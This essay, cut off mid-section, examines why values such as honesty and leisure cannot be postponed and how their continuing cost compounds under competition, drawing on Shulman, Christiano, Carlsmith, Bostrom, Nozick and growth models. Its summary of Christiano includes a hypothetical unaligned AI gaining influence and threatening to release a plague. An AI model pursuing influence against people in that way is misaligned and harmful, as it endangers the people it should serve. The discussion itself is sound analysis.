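# Values that cannot be deferred: the continuing competitive cost of side constraints and process values

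## Values that can wait and values that cannot

People, companies and states compete for resources, and most of them also care about something besides winning. How much this disadvantages them depends largely on when they have to act on what they care about. Some values are deferrable, meaning that their holder can serve them as well or better later, after gathering resources. A person who wants to endow a hospital loses little by getting rich first. Other values are non-deferrable, meaning that an agent who fails to honour them when acting violates or loses them. A trader who cheats customers for twenty years and then starts dealing fairly has not been honest all along.

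Suppose two trading houses have the same capital, skill and information, but one will lie to a customer or squeeze a desperate supplier whenever that pays, and the other will do neither. In most deals this makes no difference, because the honest offer is also the most profitable one. But in one deal out of fifty, a lie would bring in more than the best honest alternative, and the scrupulous house forgoes the difference each time. This is a continuing cost, meaning the resources or growth that an agent gives up in each period because of a value it holds. The refusal may also attract customers, who like a house they can trust. Such a competitive gain is an offsetting benefit. The net cost is the continuing cost minus the offsetting benefit, and it may be negative.

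A refusal to lie or exploit is a side constraint, a limit on which actions an agent may take, whatever goal the action would serve. A process value is a value placed on how something is done or experienced, apart from the result. For example, a baker who kneads by hand because she likes kneading has a process value. Either can expose its holder to selection, the process by which types that grow or survive better become a larger share of a population. If firms that lie earn a little more each year and use the money to open more branches, their share of the trade grows, even if nobody intends this and no honest firm goes bankrupt.

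### Winning first and spending afterwards

In 2012 Carl Shulman, a researcher on artificial intelligence and the long-term future, described a race in which good values put their holders at almost no disadvantage. Two advanced civilizations sit near each other in an otherwise uninhabited universe and begin to colonize it at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for great numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as fast as they can, which makes them power-maximizing agents, meaning that they value growth and resources for their own sake. Any star the Eudaimonians devote to happiness can't be used to build more ships, so Shulman argued that they should wait. They can colonize at very nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then turn what they hold into good lives. This is an accumulate-first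 strategy, in which an agent competes for resources exactly as its rivals do and turns to its own values only afterwards.

Shulman guessed that carrying an instruction to produce welfare at the end of the journey might slow colonizers by only one part in a trillion. The fastest colonizers would probably be self-replicating probes, which land at a star, build copies of themselves and launch the copies onward. Each probe has to carry an AI that can run the enterprise, along with star charts and a technical library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The instruction might add one part in a billion to that data. The probes could even leave out the details and carry only an order to obey messages that travel behind the frontier. Data storage is also a small part of a probe's mass compared with propulsion, fuel and factories. At Shulman's estimate, the Eudaimonians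 would fall 0.01 light-years behind the Locusts over 10 billion light-years. Chance would make far bigger differences, through uneven gaps between stars or a meteorite strike.

Even so small a penalty would ruin the Eudaimonians if the race had no end. If the two civilizations started ten light-years apart, then after a trillion trillion light-years of travel, a lag of one part in a trillion would have grown to a trillion light-years. The faster probes would long since have surrounded the slower ones and taken nearly everything beyond them. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so only those within a few billion light-years are potentially within reach, and the race ends too soon for the penalty to matter.

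The Eudaimonians have to stay patient for the whole expansion. Shulman thought that digital minds could preserve a goal far better than animals preserve their genes, because they can compare redundant copies and correct the errors. If dismantling a solar system noticeably sped up their expansion, the Eudaimonians would do that too, as long as they valued the extra territory more than the resources they burned. They would do less of this as the unclaimed galaxies ran out.

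This argument depends on the premise that welfare can come after the race. To the Eudaimonians, a happy life in ten billion years is as good as a happy life today, and how they took a galaxy doesn't affect the value of what they later build there. Without that premise, the small size of the payload proves very little. An order never to deceive a rival would fit into a probe's memory as easily as an order to build happy worlds, but the competitive disadvantage it creates depends on how often deception would have been the winning move, not on the order's length.

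One of Shulman's readers asked whether the probes themselves might be sentient and suffer throughout the race. Shulman answered that a probe is mostly propulsion, fuel and machinery, with little room for computation, so even very bad experiences in its control systems would hardly change the total. That is a fair answer for someone who adds up good and bad experiences across all of time, but it doesn't address the concern of someone who thinks it wrong to build a suffering creature in order to win. That person would have to design different, perhaps slower, probes from the first launch.

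### Copying a rival's strategy

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a more general form of the argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He imagined a world in which unaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that people do not share, controls 1 per cent of all resources and people control the other 99 per cent. If people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and each group gained influence as effectively as the AI did, then at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources would go, in expectation, to things that people like.

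The mathematical basis for this hope is a theorem in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, each player picks an action and the players then divide a fixed total. A player's portion depends on the actions, and perhaps on some unknown fact about the world, but never on who the player is. Suppose a coalition contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows the policy of everyone outside it. It can form k − 1 groups, each the size of the minority, and have each group independently draw its actions from the same probability distribution as the minority. Any remaining players can act as they like. By symmetry, each group expects the same portion as the minority, so the minority can expect at most 1/k of the total and the coalition at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact is. Setting k to 100 gives Christiano's 99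 per cent.

Taylor saw a difficulty in applying this to real life. The best way to gather resources depends on an agent's position, and it is not obvious what it means to copy the policy of someone in a different position. A plainer obstacle for agents with scruples is that the proof requires every player to be free to take every action, and a player who will not lie has fewer actions available. The proof also measures success only in portions. An agent that could bring itself to lie, but would hate having done so, can match its rival's portion and still do worse by its own standards.

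Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is the premise that lets the argument apply outside theory. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Christiano calls influence "flexible" when people can decide later what to do with it, so deferral is part of the definition. He found the assumption most plausible for gathering resources, where an aligned AI can do what its rival does, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". He did not think the assumption was strictly true and listed eleven ways it could fail, but he proposed treating it as a good enough approximation.

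Christiano's eleventh exception concerns everything people care about other than their influence over the distant future. Suppose an AI with 1 per cent of all resources spends everything on gaining influence, while people spend only a tenth of theirs. Christiano wrote that it would not be too surprising if the AI ended up with 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1. (The exact figure is a little over 9 per cent, or 1 part out of 10.9.) He regarded this as a one-time advantage. People who prefer to enjoy their resources now have less weight among those competing for the long run, and the competition then continues as before. A majority might even recover the loss, for example by taxing savers.

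Christiano recognized that scruples about how to acquire resources fit the strategy-stealing assumption less well than a desire to spend them does. Someone who spends money on a holiday can still invest the rest as profitably as anyone else, whereas scruples can limit how fast the rest grows. He wrote that an agent without such scruples "could potentially pull ahead", and he thought strong scruples probably do break the assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous.

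Christiano tied the same exception to keeping people safe. People have to stay alive and sane to work out what they want from the future, and an AI that cares only about making paperclips can threaten to release a plague. He thought it workable, as an extreme measure, to put people into storage and revive them later. They could guard against manipulation by talking with one another only in tightly controlled settings. Both measures would mean deferring ordinary life. He expected most people to be very unhappy with a world in which storage became necessary, and their unhappiness is a fair measure of how much they would lose by deferring some of their values.

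Christiano guessed, without confidence, that none of this would matter much quantitatively, because people's short-term preferences are mostly compatible with defending themselves and acquiring resources. He offered no calculation. If those preferences are only mostly compatible, a scruple that seldom gets in the way can still put its holder far behind if the competition goes on long enough, much as a lag of a trillionth would in an endless version of Shulman's race.

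In the comments, Wei Dai told Christiano that the talk of a one-time advantage was too glib. Dai argued that if people would, on reflection, wish they had given the long term more weight, even a single loss of ground could forfeit much of the universe's potential value, and he was not sure it would happen only once. Christiano replied that he too worried about people who neither understand nor care about the long-term future. They were discussing spending, but Dai's doubt applies more strongly to scruples. A person can decide to stop spending, but can't stop refusing to lie without giving up the value, and continuing to refuse brings the same disadvantage in the next round of competition.

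### Costs that lie in the values themselves

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two competitive disadvantages of building AI with good values, which discussions of AI often conflate. The first is that getting an AI system to pursue good ends may be technically harder than getting it to pursue other ends. For example, a developer who aims at clicks has an easier job because clicks are easier to measure than goodness. Better engineering could shrink this disadvantage, perhaps to nothing. The second comes from the content of the values themselves. Carlsmith's example was deontological constraints, rules that forbid certain kinds of action whatever the results. If the people behind an AI will not lie, cheat or steal, and the AI serves their values faithfully, it will not do these things either, but a rival's AI may. Better engineering cannot remove this second disadvantage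 and, if anything, makes it more consistent, because a more faithful AI follows the constraints more reliably.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) considers the same possibility for AI agents that deal with one another on behalf of people and firms, namely that competition may gradually select against constraints meant to limit harmful behaviour. As an existing example of such constraints, the paper cites the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its AI model Claude, which combines "hard constraints" that nobody may negotiate away with other behaviour that operators and users can adjust.

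Carlsmith's list of competitive disadvantages includes much more than rules against lying. The most effective strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, or risks that only some agents mind. Good agents may have frail human beings to protect. An agent that does not care whether its successors share its values can skip the work of making sure they do. Some values may be easier to persuade people to adopt. Agents that reflect less may move faster, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. A locust may also gain speed through waste, burning up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, while agents that value the galaxy would lose too much by doing the same.

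Only some of these come from values that cannot wait. The clear cases are the rule against lying and the objection to exploitation, because the means themselves are wrong and the wrong is done once the agent uses them. The others have different sources. Persuasiveness depends on what human minds accept, and a reckless agent may want exactly the same things as a careful one. The Eudaimonians lose from wasted galaxies because they were saving them for later.

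An audience member objected that many of these asymmetries could favour either side, because bad agents may have inhibitions of their own. Carlsmith granted much of this. He said it would be surprising if no value system had an edge over one's own, and that anyone trying to refute the strategy-stealing assumption can choose the most difficult opponent. A constraint is a handicap only against a rival who lacks it, but he still found the deontological case worrying, because keeping up with the most competitive strategies could require good agents to be ruthless in many ways.

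He also distinguished this problem from races that every participant would prefer to stop. In an arms race, two states build large arsenals out of fear of each other, though both would rather have small ones and spend the money elsewhere. Agreement is hard to reach in practice, but both sides have a reason to want it. The same is true of the honest trading house and its rival if the rival also dislikes lying and lies only to keep up. But if the rival does not mind lying, a pact would only take away its advantage, so it will sign only under compulsion or in return for something else. Locusts are the extreme case. They like burning galaxies and building weapons, so there is no shared loss to bargain over. Carlsmith's answer to them was to constrain the competition itself, though he stressed the dangers of doing so.

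### All work and no fun

Process values include enjoying things like humour, love, games, dancing, friendship and parenting for their own sake. Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, pointed out that such enjoyment gives human life much of its meaning. The inclination to do these things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but nothing guarantees that it will keep helping. In the scenario Bostrom called "All-Work-And-No-Fun", the fittest way of life is "non-stop high-intensity drudgery", dull and repetitive work aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some measure of economic output. Even if the workers were conscious, their world would have lost most of what makes life worth living.

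People can have fun today because they have slack, meaning they can survive without being maximally efficient. Bostrom attributed this slack to a temporary imbalance in which the economy has grown faster than the population, raising average income. The population has grown slowly because people take years to mature and often want few children. He then considered human minds running as software, which could copy themselves almost instantly. Their numbers would grow faster than any plausible economy, and unless society limited the copying, average income would fall until nobody could afford to make copies often. A taste for dancing, which matters little in a rich society, may decide who stays in business when incomes are near subsistence.

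Fun may bring benefits that offset the resources it uses, in which case it might survive hard competition. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that only a fit bird can sustain, and wit or dancing may similarly be evidence of qualities that are otherwise hard to see. Bostrom doubted that one could count on this. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and advanced beings may not reproduce sexually. They may also have more efficient ways to prove their worth, just as lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits. And display that uses up resources need not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed in potlatch ceremonies by destroying great stores of accumulated wealth.

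Agents who value leisure might try to defer it as the Eudaimonians do, working like everyone else until the competition is over, but this requires the competition to end. Shulman's ends when the reachable galaxies run out, while the one Bostrom described has no built-in end, so leisure could be deferred forever. Bostrom noted that some pleasure-loving agents might survive against more efficient rivals only by losing their inclinations or by keeping them "perpetually suppressed". He also expected that groups that foresaw defeat might cut back on their enjoyments before any rival had overtaken them.

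Bostrom distinguished two senses in which one kind of agent can be outcompeted. In the absolute sense, its rivals gradually acquire its resources until it has none and dies out, as usually happens in nature. In the relative sense, it survives, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but its share of the population and of total wealth keeps falling. For example, if an honest trading house's capital stays at 100 while its rival's grows from 100 to 900, the house has lost no capital, but its share of the trade's capital has fallen from half to a tenth.

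Bostrom questioned whether the pleasure-loving agents could protect their property in the long run. If they couldn't, their relative decline would eventually become absolute. Even if they could, he thought the outcome would be a disaster, because resources that might have supported worthwhile lives would have gone to agents that place no value on such lives. That judgment suits someone who wants as much of the good thing in the world as possible. But someone who cares only that their own dealings are honest might not much mind if the house's share fell to a tenth, as long as the house could still pay its staff.

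## Why constraints and ways of acting cannot be saved for later

The owner of a trading house could care about honesty in two ways. She might want as few lies told in the trade as possible, or she might refuse to lie. If she wants fewer lies, she can put off being honest. Suppose she makes 1,000 deals a year and lies in the 20 where lying is profitable. After ten years she has told 200 lies and outgrown her rivals. She then buys them and makes their staff deal honestly, which prevents 500 lies a year. Within five months she has prevented more lies than she told. An owner who refuses to lie can't follow this plan, however many lies it would prevent.

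The political philosopher Robert Nozick drew this distinction for rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone can treat violations of rights as a bad thing to minimize, a view Nozick called a "utilitarianism of rights". He pointed out that this view would sometimes require people to violate rights. For example, if a mob enraged by a crime is killing people and burning part of a town, an official might punish a man he knows to be innocent in order to calm the mob and prevent many other violations. An official who treats rights as side constraints may not do this. In Nozick's scheme, a person with a goal G and constraints C first rules out every act that would violate C, then picks whichever remaining act best serves G. An act that violates C stays ruled out even if G includes reducing other people's violations of C and the act would serve that goal.

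### The paradox of deontology

Deontology is the family of moral views that include such constraints. Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-centred restrictions, rationality, and the virtues*, wrote that there is "a distinct air of paradox" about them. His term for a constraint was an agent-centred restriction, roughly one that people must sometimes obey even when violating it would reduce the total number of violations and have no other morally relevant effect. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes a case of this form, in which one person's lie would set off a chain of events that stops two other people from lying to two other victims. Most people think that she still shouldn't lie. The argument against them has four premises:

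1. A lie of this kind is a bad thing, and everyone has reason to want it not to happen.
2. If nothing else differs, two such lies are worse than one.
3. When nothing else is at stake, a rational person may bring about the less bad of two outcomes.
4. Sometimes the only way to prevent two lies is to tell one.

It follows that a person may sometimes lie to prevent more lies, which the constraint forbids. Since situations like Hurley's can arise, anyone who keeps the constraint has to reject one of the other premises.

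Nozick rejected adding up gains and losses across people. A patient who puts up with the dentist's drill gets the benefit herself, but a person whom others sacrifice for the greater good gets nothing back. There is no larger being, he argued, that suffers the loss and enjoys the gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* gives a utilitarian reply that it may be rational to reduce losses wherever they fall, and the trip to the dentist is just the case where they all fall on one person. Even if losses to different people don't add up, this shows only that nobody has to sacrifice herself for others. Nozick also needed to show that it is wrong to sacrifice someone else. According to the encyclopedia, he offers suggestive material for this but no compelling case, and that seems right.

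A more common reply is to reject the idea that everyone has the same reason to prevent a lie, whoever tells it. On this view, constraints are agent-relative, meaning that each person has a special reason not to lie herself. Hurley's character is responsible for her own lie in a way that she isn't responsible for the lies of the other two. Scheffler described two broader strategies for defending constraints. Defenders can try to show that constraints fit the ordinary idea of rationality as getting the most of what one has reason to want, or they can argue that there is more to rationality than that.

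### Breaking one promise to keep five

Agent-relativity doesn't settle what to do when all the violations would be one's own. Suppose a merchant knows that if she keeps a promise to a supplier today, she will run short of cash and have to break five similar promises next year. Christa Johnson (2019) raised the same problem using killings instead of promises, and argued in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology* that a constraint has to be relative to time as well as to the agent.

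Let b(i, t) be the number of promises that person i breaks at time t. Someone who wants as little promise-breaking as possible minimizes the sum of b(i, t) over all people and all times. An agent-relative rule leaves out other people, so the merchant minimizes the sum of b(me, t) over all times. That sum is 1 if she breaks today's promise and 5 if she keeps it, so she should break it. A rule that forbids this must also leave out other times, so that at each moment she minimizes b(me, now). Today's count is 1 if she breaks the promise and 0 if she keeps it, regardless of what happens to next year's promises, so she should keep it.

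An agent can't put off honoring a constraint until it has accumulated resources if the constraint applies to what the agent is doing now. A trader who wants to tell as few lies as possible over her whole life could lie freely while she is poor, expecting to face less temptation once she is rich. She can't do this if her rule concerns only whether she is lying now, because telling fewer lies later wouldn't count in favor of lying today.

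*A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* rejects the time index. It defends a duty to violate some rights now when this is necessary to avoid violating more later, and derives that duty from widely accepted requirements of consistency in choice. This view is appealing in the merchant's case, because she follows her rule at every moment and still breaks five promises when she could have broken one.

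Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, added that a rule about the present moment is not enough. If a person could easily do something today that would save her from breaking a promise tomorrow, she does wrong by not doing it, although she breaks no promise today. She therefore needs a second rule, about her future conduct, and Hammerton thinks the only suitable one is to minimize her own promise-breaking over time. But the person could adopt that rule in Nozick's way, as a goal to pursue only through acts that break no promise now.

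The merchant's predicament is also less common in competition than it seems. Her five later breaches are forced on her, whereas a trader's later lies are mostly up to the trader. If the trader can refrain next year, she doesn't need to lie today in order to lie less then. She has that excuse only if she expects to be forced to lie or to be too weak-willed to refrain.

Some philosophers restate constraints as goals. Nozick considered a goal in which "my violating rights" has infinite negative weight, so that no number of prevented violations could outweigh it, and dismissed such restatements as "gimmicky". Hammerton takes them seriously. He imagines that Sylvia has made three comparable promises, all due now, and must break either one or two of them. Under a flat ban on promise-breaking, both options are wrong, so the ban gives her no basis for choosing, though she should clearly break only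 one. He concludes that constraints are instructions to minimize one's own violations, either overall or at each moment. Johnson replies that Sylvia ought to break one promise, but that doing so is still wrong and guilt is appropriate.

This dispute matters less for competition than it might seem. An owner who gives infinite weight to the goal that she herself not lie now turns down the same deals, and loses the same money, as an owner who obeys a constraint against lying. Restating the constraint as a goal would make honesty deferrable only if the goal left out the word "now".

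Moderate deontologists hold that we may break a constraint when obeying it would allow enough harm. A trader who accepts this could lie to prevent a catastrophe. But in ordinary business each lie would gain her only a little, and no single refusal would ruin her, so she never reaches the threshold for lying and keeps forgoing those gains.

### Valuing how things are done

Process values are hard to postpone for a related reason. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) distinguished the culmination outcome of a choice, its final state, from the comprehensive outcome, which also includes how that state came about. In his example, a guest at a garden party would be delighted if the host led her to the most comfortable chair, but she won't rush over to take it herself, even though she would end up in the same chair. Her preferences look inconsistent only if the description of the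 outcome leaves out who chose the chair.

A fortune of 900 made by fair dealing and a fortune of 900 made by cheating are the same culmination outcome. The accumulate-first strategy suits people who are indifferent between the two, because it preserves only the money for later use. Someone who cares about the comprehensive outcome also cares how she made the money, and spending it well later can't change that.

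The economists Bruno Frey, Matthias Benz and Alois Stutzer gave the name procedural utility to the well-being people get from the processes they live and act under, apart from what those processes produce. Their paper *Introducing Procedural Utility* (2003) traced it to psychological needs for autonomy, competence and connection with others. This explains why university staff can resent a decision they agree with if nobody consulted them.

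Their main example is a 1993 study by Allan Lind and colleagues of people whose lawsuits went to arbitration. The court ordered an award, and each side could accept it or insist on a trial. People were more likely to accept a favourable award, but whether they thought the procedure was fair mattered much more. This is good evidence that people act on more than the money at stake, but weaker evidence about their well-being, because the study measured whether they accepted the award, not how they felt afterwards.

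A fair hearing is hard to save for later, whether or not it counts as an outcome. If a court hears a defendant only after she has served her sentence, it hasn't given her the same good at a later date. In reply to the objection that a fair hearing is just another outcome, Frey and colleagues argued that economists in practice define outcomes much more narrowly, often as money. They added that a separate name is useful in the same way that the term "transaction costs" is, although those were always costs.

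Unlike constraints, process values can be traded off against money. Frey and Stutzer (2005), in *Beyond outcomes*, counted activities that people like or dislike for their own sake as one source of procedural utility. For example, a baker who likes kneading by hand might, for enough money, buy a machine or knead by hand only on Saturdays. A person who refuses to lie can't make a similar compromise, because lying on some days would still break her constraint.

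### What postponement destroys

The values in the table run from the easiest to postpone to the hardest.

| Value | What its holder loses by waiting | How long it can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure | Free time at a particular age | Until illness or death |
| A craft tradition | The skill, once its last teachers die | About a working lifetime, or longer if a few people keep practising |
| Care for people alive now | The chance to help those people | As long as they live and their need can wait |
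| Not exploiting others | A record of not having used anyone | No time at all, though the exploiter may repay some losses |
| Honesty | The truthfulness of what she said | No time at all |

People can postpone leisure fairly easily within their own lives, for example by working eighty-hour weeks at thirty and retiring at fifty, but they can't postpone it past their deaths. If a family works without rest for three generations, its great-grandchildren may have an easy life, but the people who did the work never get their free time. Some leisure can't be postponed even by a few years. If a parent puts off a summer with her four-year-old for ten years, the child will be fourteen.

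A town of weavers that buys power looms can keep its craft tradition alive by running one workshop by hand, and it gives up very little output by doing so. If it closes the last workshop, it can reopen it ten years later, while the old weavers can still teach. After sixty years, someone might reconstruct the technique from books and surviving cloth, but that would revive the tradition rather than continue it. Keeping one workshop open also doesn't help a weaver who wanted to spend her own life weaving by hand.

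Whether someone can postpone helping others depends on whom they want to help. A philanthropist who wants to help whoever is badly off can invest her money and perhaps help more people in fifty years, but a son who wants his mother to be comfortable has to act while she is alive. Much ordinary concern is for particular people, as the son's is, and a larger fund for strangers doesn't replace it.

Exploitation is harder to classify because people object to it for different reasons. Someone who objects only because it leaves the victims poorer can hope to make them richer later, but that would not answer an objection to using people. Nozick's account of using people helps to distinguish the cases. He thought that in an ordinary exchange you are not using the other side merely as a means if they gain enough to go through with it, even if they dislike some of what you will do with the goods. But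 he thought you are using them as a means if they would have refused to deal with you had they known your purposes, even if you pay them well.

On that account, a shop that openly raises the price of snow shovels after a storm may not be using its customers, since they can see the price and decide whether to buy. But Frey and colleagues cite a survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler in which 82 per cent of respondents thought such a price rise unfair. A shopkeeper who agrees with them gives up the extra money on the morning after the storm, the only time she could have charged it.

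### Delegation, compensation and suspension

The owner who refuses to lie might hire a broker who will. If her only rule is that she must not lie herself, hiring the broker seems to comply. Hammerton discusses a cleaner version, in which a person sets up a computer program to steal from someone's account and can't turn it off. He argues that the person does wrong when he sets up the program, not when it takes the money. If he apologized and the victim forgave him before the program ran, he would have nothing more to feel guilty about when it did.

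A human broker, unlike a program, makes his own choice, and an agent-relative rule was supposed to make each person answerable only for her own lies. Delegation therefore escapes a rule that covers only what the owner herself says, but few people who object to lying hold so narrow a rule. If the owner picks the broker because he lies, pays him a share of the proceeds and avoids asking questions, she is deceiving her customers through him. A rule against deceiving people, or against getting others to do it, forbids the hiring itself, so it applies on the day she hires him.

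Delegation works much better for some other values. The owner can hire a manager and take the afternoon off, and if the manager likes the work, the only cost is the salary. The son can pay a nurse to look after his mother, unless part of what he values is looking after her himself. The baker can hand over her accounts, but not the kneading, because she values doing that herself.

Compensation comes closest to working in cases of exploitation. Suppose a trader tricks a supplier out of 60 and makes 100 from it. She invests the 100 at 7 per cent and has 197 after ten years. She then repays the supplier 118, which is the 60 with the same interest, and keeps 79. If the supplier's only claim is to be left no worse off, she has met it and still made a profit.

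According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick took a similar view in one part of his book, where he allowed people to cross some of another person's boundaries without consent if they pay due compensation. Lawyers call this protection by a liability rule, while a property rule would require consent first. But Nozick also wrote that a system allowing people to cross boundaries for a payment "embodies the use of persons as means", and elsewhere in the book he insisted on consent. The trader has still used the supplier, even if repayment restores the supplier's welfare.

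Compensating people later also has practical problems. The trader in effect took a forced loan from the supplier, who would have got nothing if her business had failed. He might also have gone bankrupt or died before the ten years were up. Once she has won, there may be nobody who can make her pay. Compensation fails more completely for dishonesty, because a customer who gets his money back has still been lied to.

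The remaining option is to suspend the value and plan to restore it. Someone who values leisure can do this by saving up free time, and a craft can survive a short break, but a constraint can't survive being suspended. If a trader plans to be honest except while she is competing, her exception applies for as long as she has rivals, so she has kept only the goal of being honest one day.

Even the goal of restoring honesty may not last. Suppose that each year there is a 3 per cent chance that she, or whoever runs the house after her, gives it up. It then has a 54 per cent chance of surviving twenty years and a 22 per cent chance of surviving fifty. The 3 per cent is only an illustration, and it could easily be too low for a firm that has suspended its scruples. Such a firm will tend to hire and promote people who are good at deceiving customers, and these people will choose the next owner's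 advisers. It will also have to tell new lies to cover old ones, so returning to honesty gets harder the longer it waits. Unlike Shulman's digital colonizers, a trading house has no exact copies to check its goals against.

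## How a continuing cost changes an agent's share over time

Suppose two trading houses start with the same capital and each earn a return of r a year on it. One, the rival, reinvests everything it earns. The other, the scrupulous house, gives up a fraction x of its income to act on its values now, perhaps by refusing to tell profitable lies or by closing early on Fridays. It reinvests the rest, so its capital grows at a rate of (1 − x)r. After t years the rival has multiplied its capital by exp(rt) and the scrupulous house by exp((1 − x)rt), so the scrupulous house has exp(−xrt) times as much capital as its rival.

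This is a toy model and its figures are only illustrations. Let G be the total factor by which the rival grows before growth ends. Since G equals exp(rt), the scrupulous house ends up with G^(−x) times the rival's capital, so the final gap depends on how much the rival grows and not on how fast. A millionfold expansion takes about 460 years at 3 per cent a year and about 140 years at 10 per cent, and the scrupulous house ends up equally far behind in both cases.

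| Income given up (x) | Capital relative to the rival's, after the rival grows a millionfold | The same, after the rival grows 10^20-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| 2 per cent | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| 10 per cent | 0.25 | 0.01 |

A ratio of 0.87 leaves the scrupulous house with 47 per cent of the two houses' combined capital, and a ratio of 0.01 with 1 per cent. The middle row applies to a house that could double its profit on one deal in fifty by lying. A civilization spreading through space might grow 10^20-fold, though no trading house will. The stars of the Milky Way give out very roughly 10^20 times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun.

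Even a large head start may not preserve a majority share. If scrupulous agents begin with 99 per cent of all resources, as people do in Christiano's example, and give up a tenth of their growth rate, they will hold just under half by the time the others' resources have grown 10^20-fold.

A single payment sets an agent back by a fixed proportion. A house that gives away a tenth of its capital once and then grows as fast as its rival will always have 0.9 times its rival's capital, whatever G is. Giving up a tenth of its income throughout a 10^20-fold expansion would leave it as far behind as giving away 99 per cent of its capital at the start.

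Scruples may also bring in business. If customers' trust adds a fraction b to the house's income, the net cost is x − b instead of x, and the ratio becomes G^(−(x − b)). If honesty costs 2 per cent of income and trust brings in 1.5 per cent, the house ends a millionfold expansion with 0.93 times its rival's capital. If trust brings in 3 per cent, it ends with 1.15 times as much. The house gains on its rival only if b exceeds x, so when the two are close, a small error in estimating either can reverse the forecast.

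A one-time benefit can't offset a continuing cost for ever. Suppose a reputation for honesty lets the house start with 20 per cent more capital than its rival, but honesty then costs it 2 per cent of its income. The house stays ahead until the rival's capital has grown about 9,100-fold, and then falls behind for good.

### Lower growth and lower output

In the toy model, any loss of income also reduces growth, but not every cost works like this. If the owners of the scrupulous house cover the cost by taking smaller dividends, they can reinvest as much as their rival does, so the house grows just as fast and the owners have less to spend. This is a level cost, which lowers income by a constant proportion, whereas a growth cost widens the gap every year. At 3 per cent growth, a house with a level cost of 10 per cent is always about three and a half years behind its rival.

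Diminishing returns can turn a growth cost into a level cost. Suppose two isolated countries have the same technology and the same number of workers, and 1 per cent more capital raises output by a third of 1 per cent. In the standard textbook model, each country builds up capital until new investment only replaces what wears out. If one country loses a tenth of its output because of its scruples, it invests less and builds up less capital, so its output settles at about 85 per cent of the other's (0.9 to the power 1.5). The ratio then stays constant, because both countries grow only as fast as the technology that both can use.

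Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes a similar correction among savers. As long as production needs workers as well as machines, people who accumulate capital drive down the return on it and drive up wages, which go to workers whether or not they save. Trammell expects this correction to fail if robots and AI become able to do all the work. Capital would then stay productive however much of it there was, and those who persistently saved more would keep growing richer relative to everyone else. Far more costs would be growth costs, including the cost of a taste for leisure or for spending now.

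The gap can also widen faster than G^(−x) if large holdings earn better returns than small ones. Trammell cites Thomas Piketty's evidence that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, apparently because they could afford better managers and a wider range of investments. If returns depend on size in this way, a scrupulous house would lose a little income at first, then earn a lower rate of return r because it was smaller.

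### Small gaps in decisive contests

In wars, takeovers and patent races, one side often wins everything. A common model of such contests sets the odds of winning equal to the ratio of the two sides' strengths, raised to a power m. In a raffle m is 1, because someone with twice as many tickets has twice the odds. When m is high, even a slightly stronger side nearly always wins.

A side that is 5 per cent weaker than its opponent has odds of 0.95 to 1 when m is 1, which gives it a 49 per cent chance of winning. When m is 20, its odds are 0.95^20, or 0.36 to 1, and its chance falls to 26 per cent.

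When a long expansion ends in a decisive contest, the two effects multiply and the odds become G^(−xm). A house that gives up 1 per cent of its income still has 87 per cent as much capital as its rival after a millionfold expansion. But if the two then fight a single contest with m at 20, and their strength is proportional to their capital, the house has only a 6 per cent chance of winning.

In both models, how well an agent does depends on its strength relative to its actual rivals. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes the economist Armen Alchian, who in 1950 compared firms to runners in a race where "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". Selection can only favour types that already exist, so if every firm in an industry is honest, none loses share because of its honesty until a dishonest firm enters.

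### Which investors survive

The most careful work on how such differences compound is about investors. Economists such as Milton Friedman had argued that markets drive out people who make bad decisions, and Lawrence Blume and David Easley examined whether this was true.

In each period of their 1992 model, one of several possible events happens, such as rain or drought, and traders can buy securities that each pay out after one particular event. A trader's rule fixes what fraction of her wealth she saves and how she divides her savings among the securities. If one trader's rule gives her wealth share a higher expected growth rate than anyone else's, she eventually owns everything, and prices settle as if she were the only trader. The best rule is to save at least as large a fraction as anyone else and divide the savings in proportion to the events' true probabilities.

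Suppose two traders both know the true probabilities, but one saves 95 per cent of her wealth each period and the other saves 94 per cent. The second trader's wealth relative to the first's halves about every 66 periods, even though preferring to consume a little more now is not a mistake. Blume and Easley point out that rational traders can lose everything to people whose rules no rational person would follow.

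Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied people who plan their spending to maximize expected satisfaction over time, rather than follow fixed rules. Their theorem assumes complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event, and an economy whose total resources stay between fixed limits. Under those conditions, a trader's survival depends on the accuracy of her beliefs and on her discount factor, the weight she gives to the next period's satisfaction relative to this one's, but not on her attitude to risk. The consumption of traders who do not survive falls towards zero.

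For events that are independent from one period to the next, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two traits in a survival index:

s = log β − I

Here β is the discount factor, and I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the true probabilities, where zero means perfect accuracy. Every trader whose index is below the highest vanishes.

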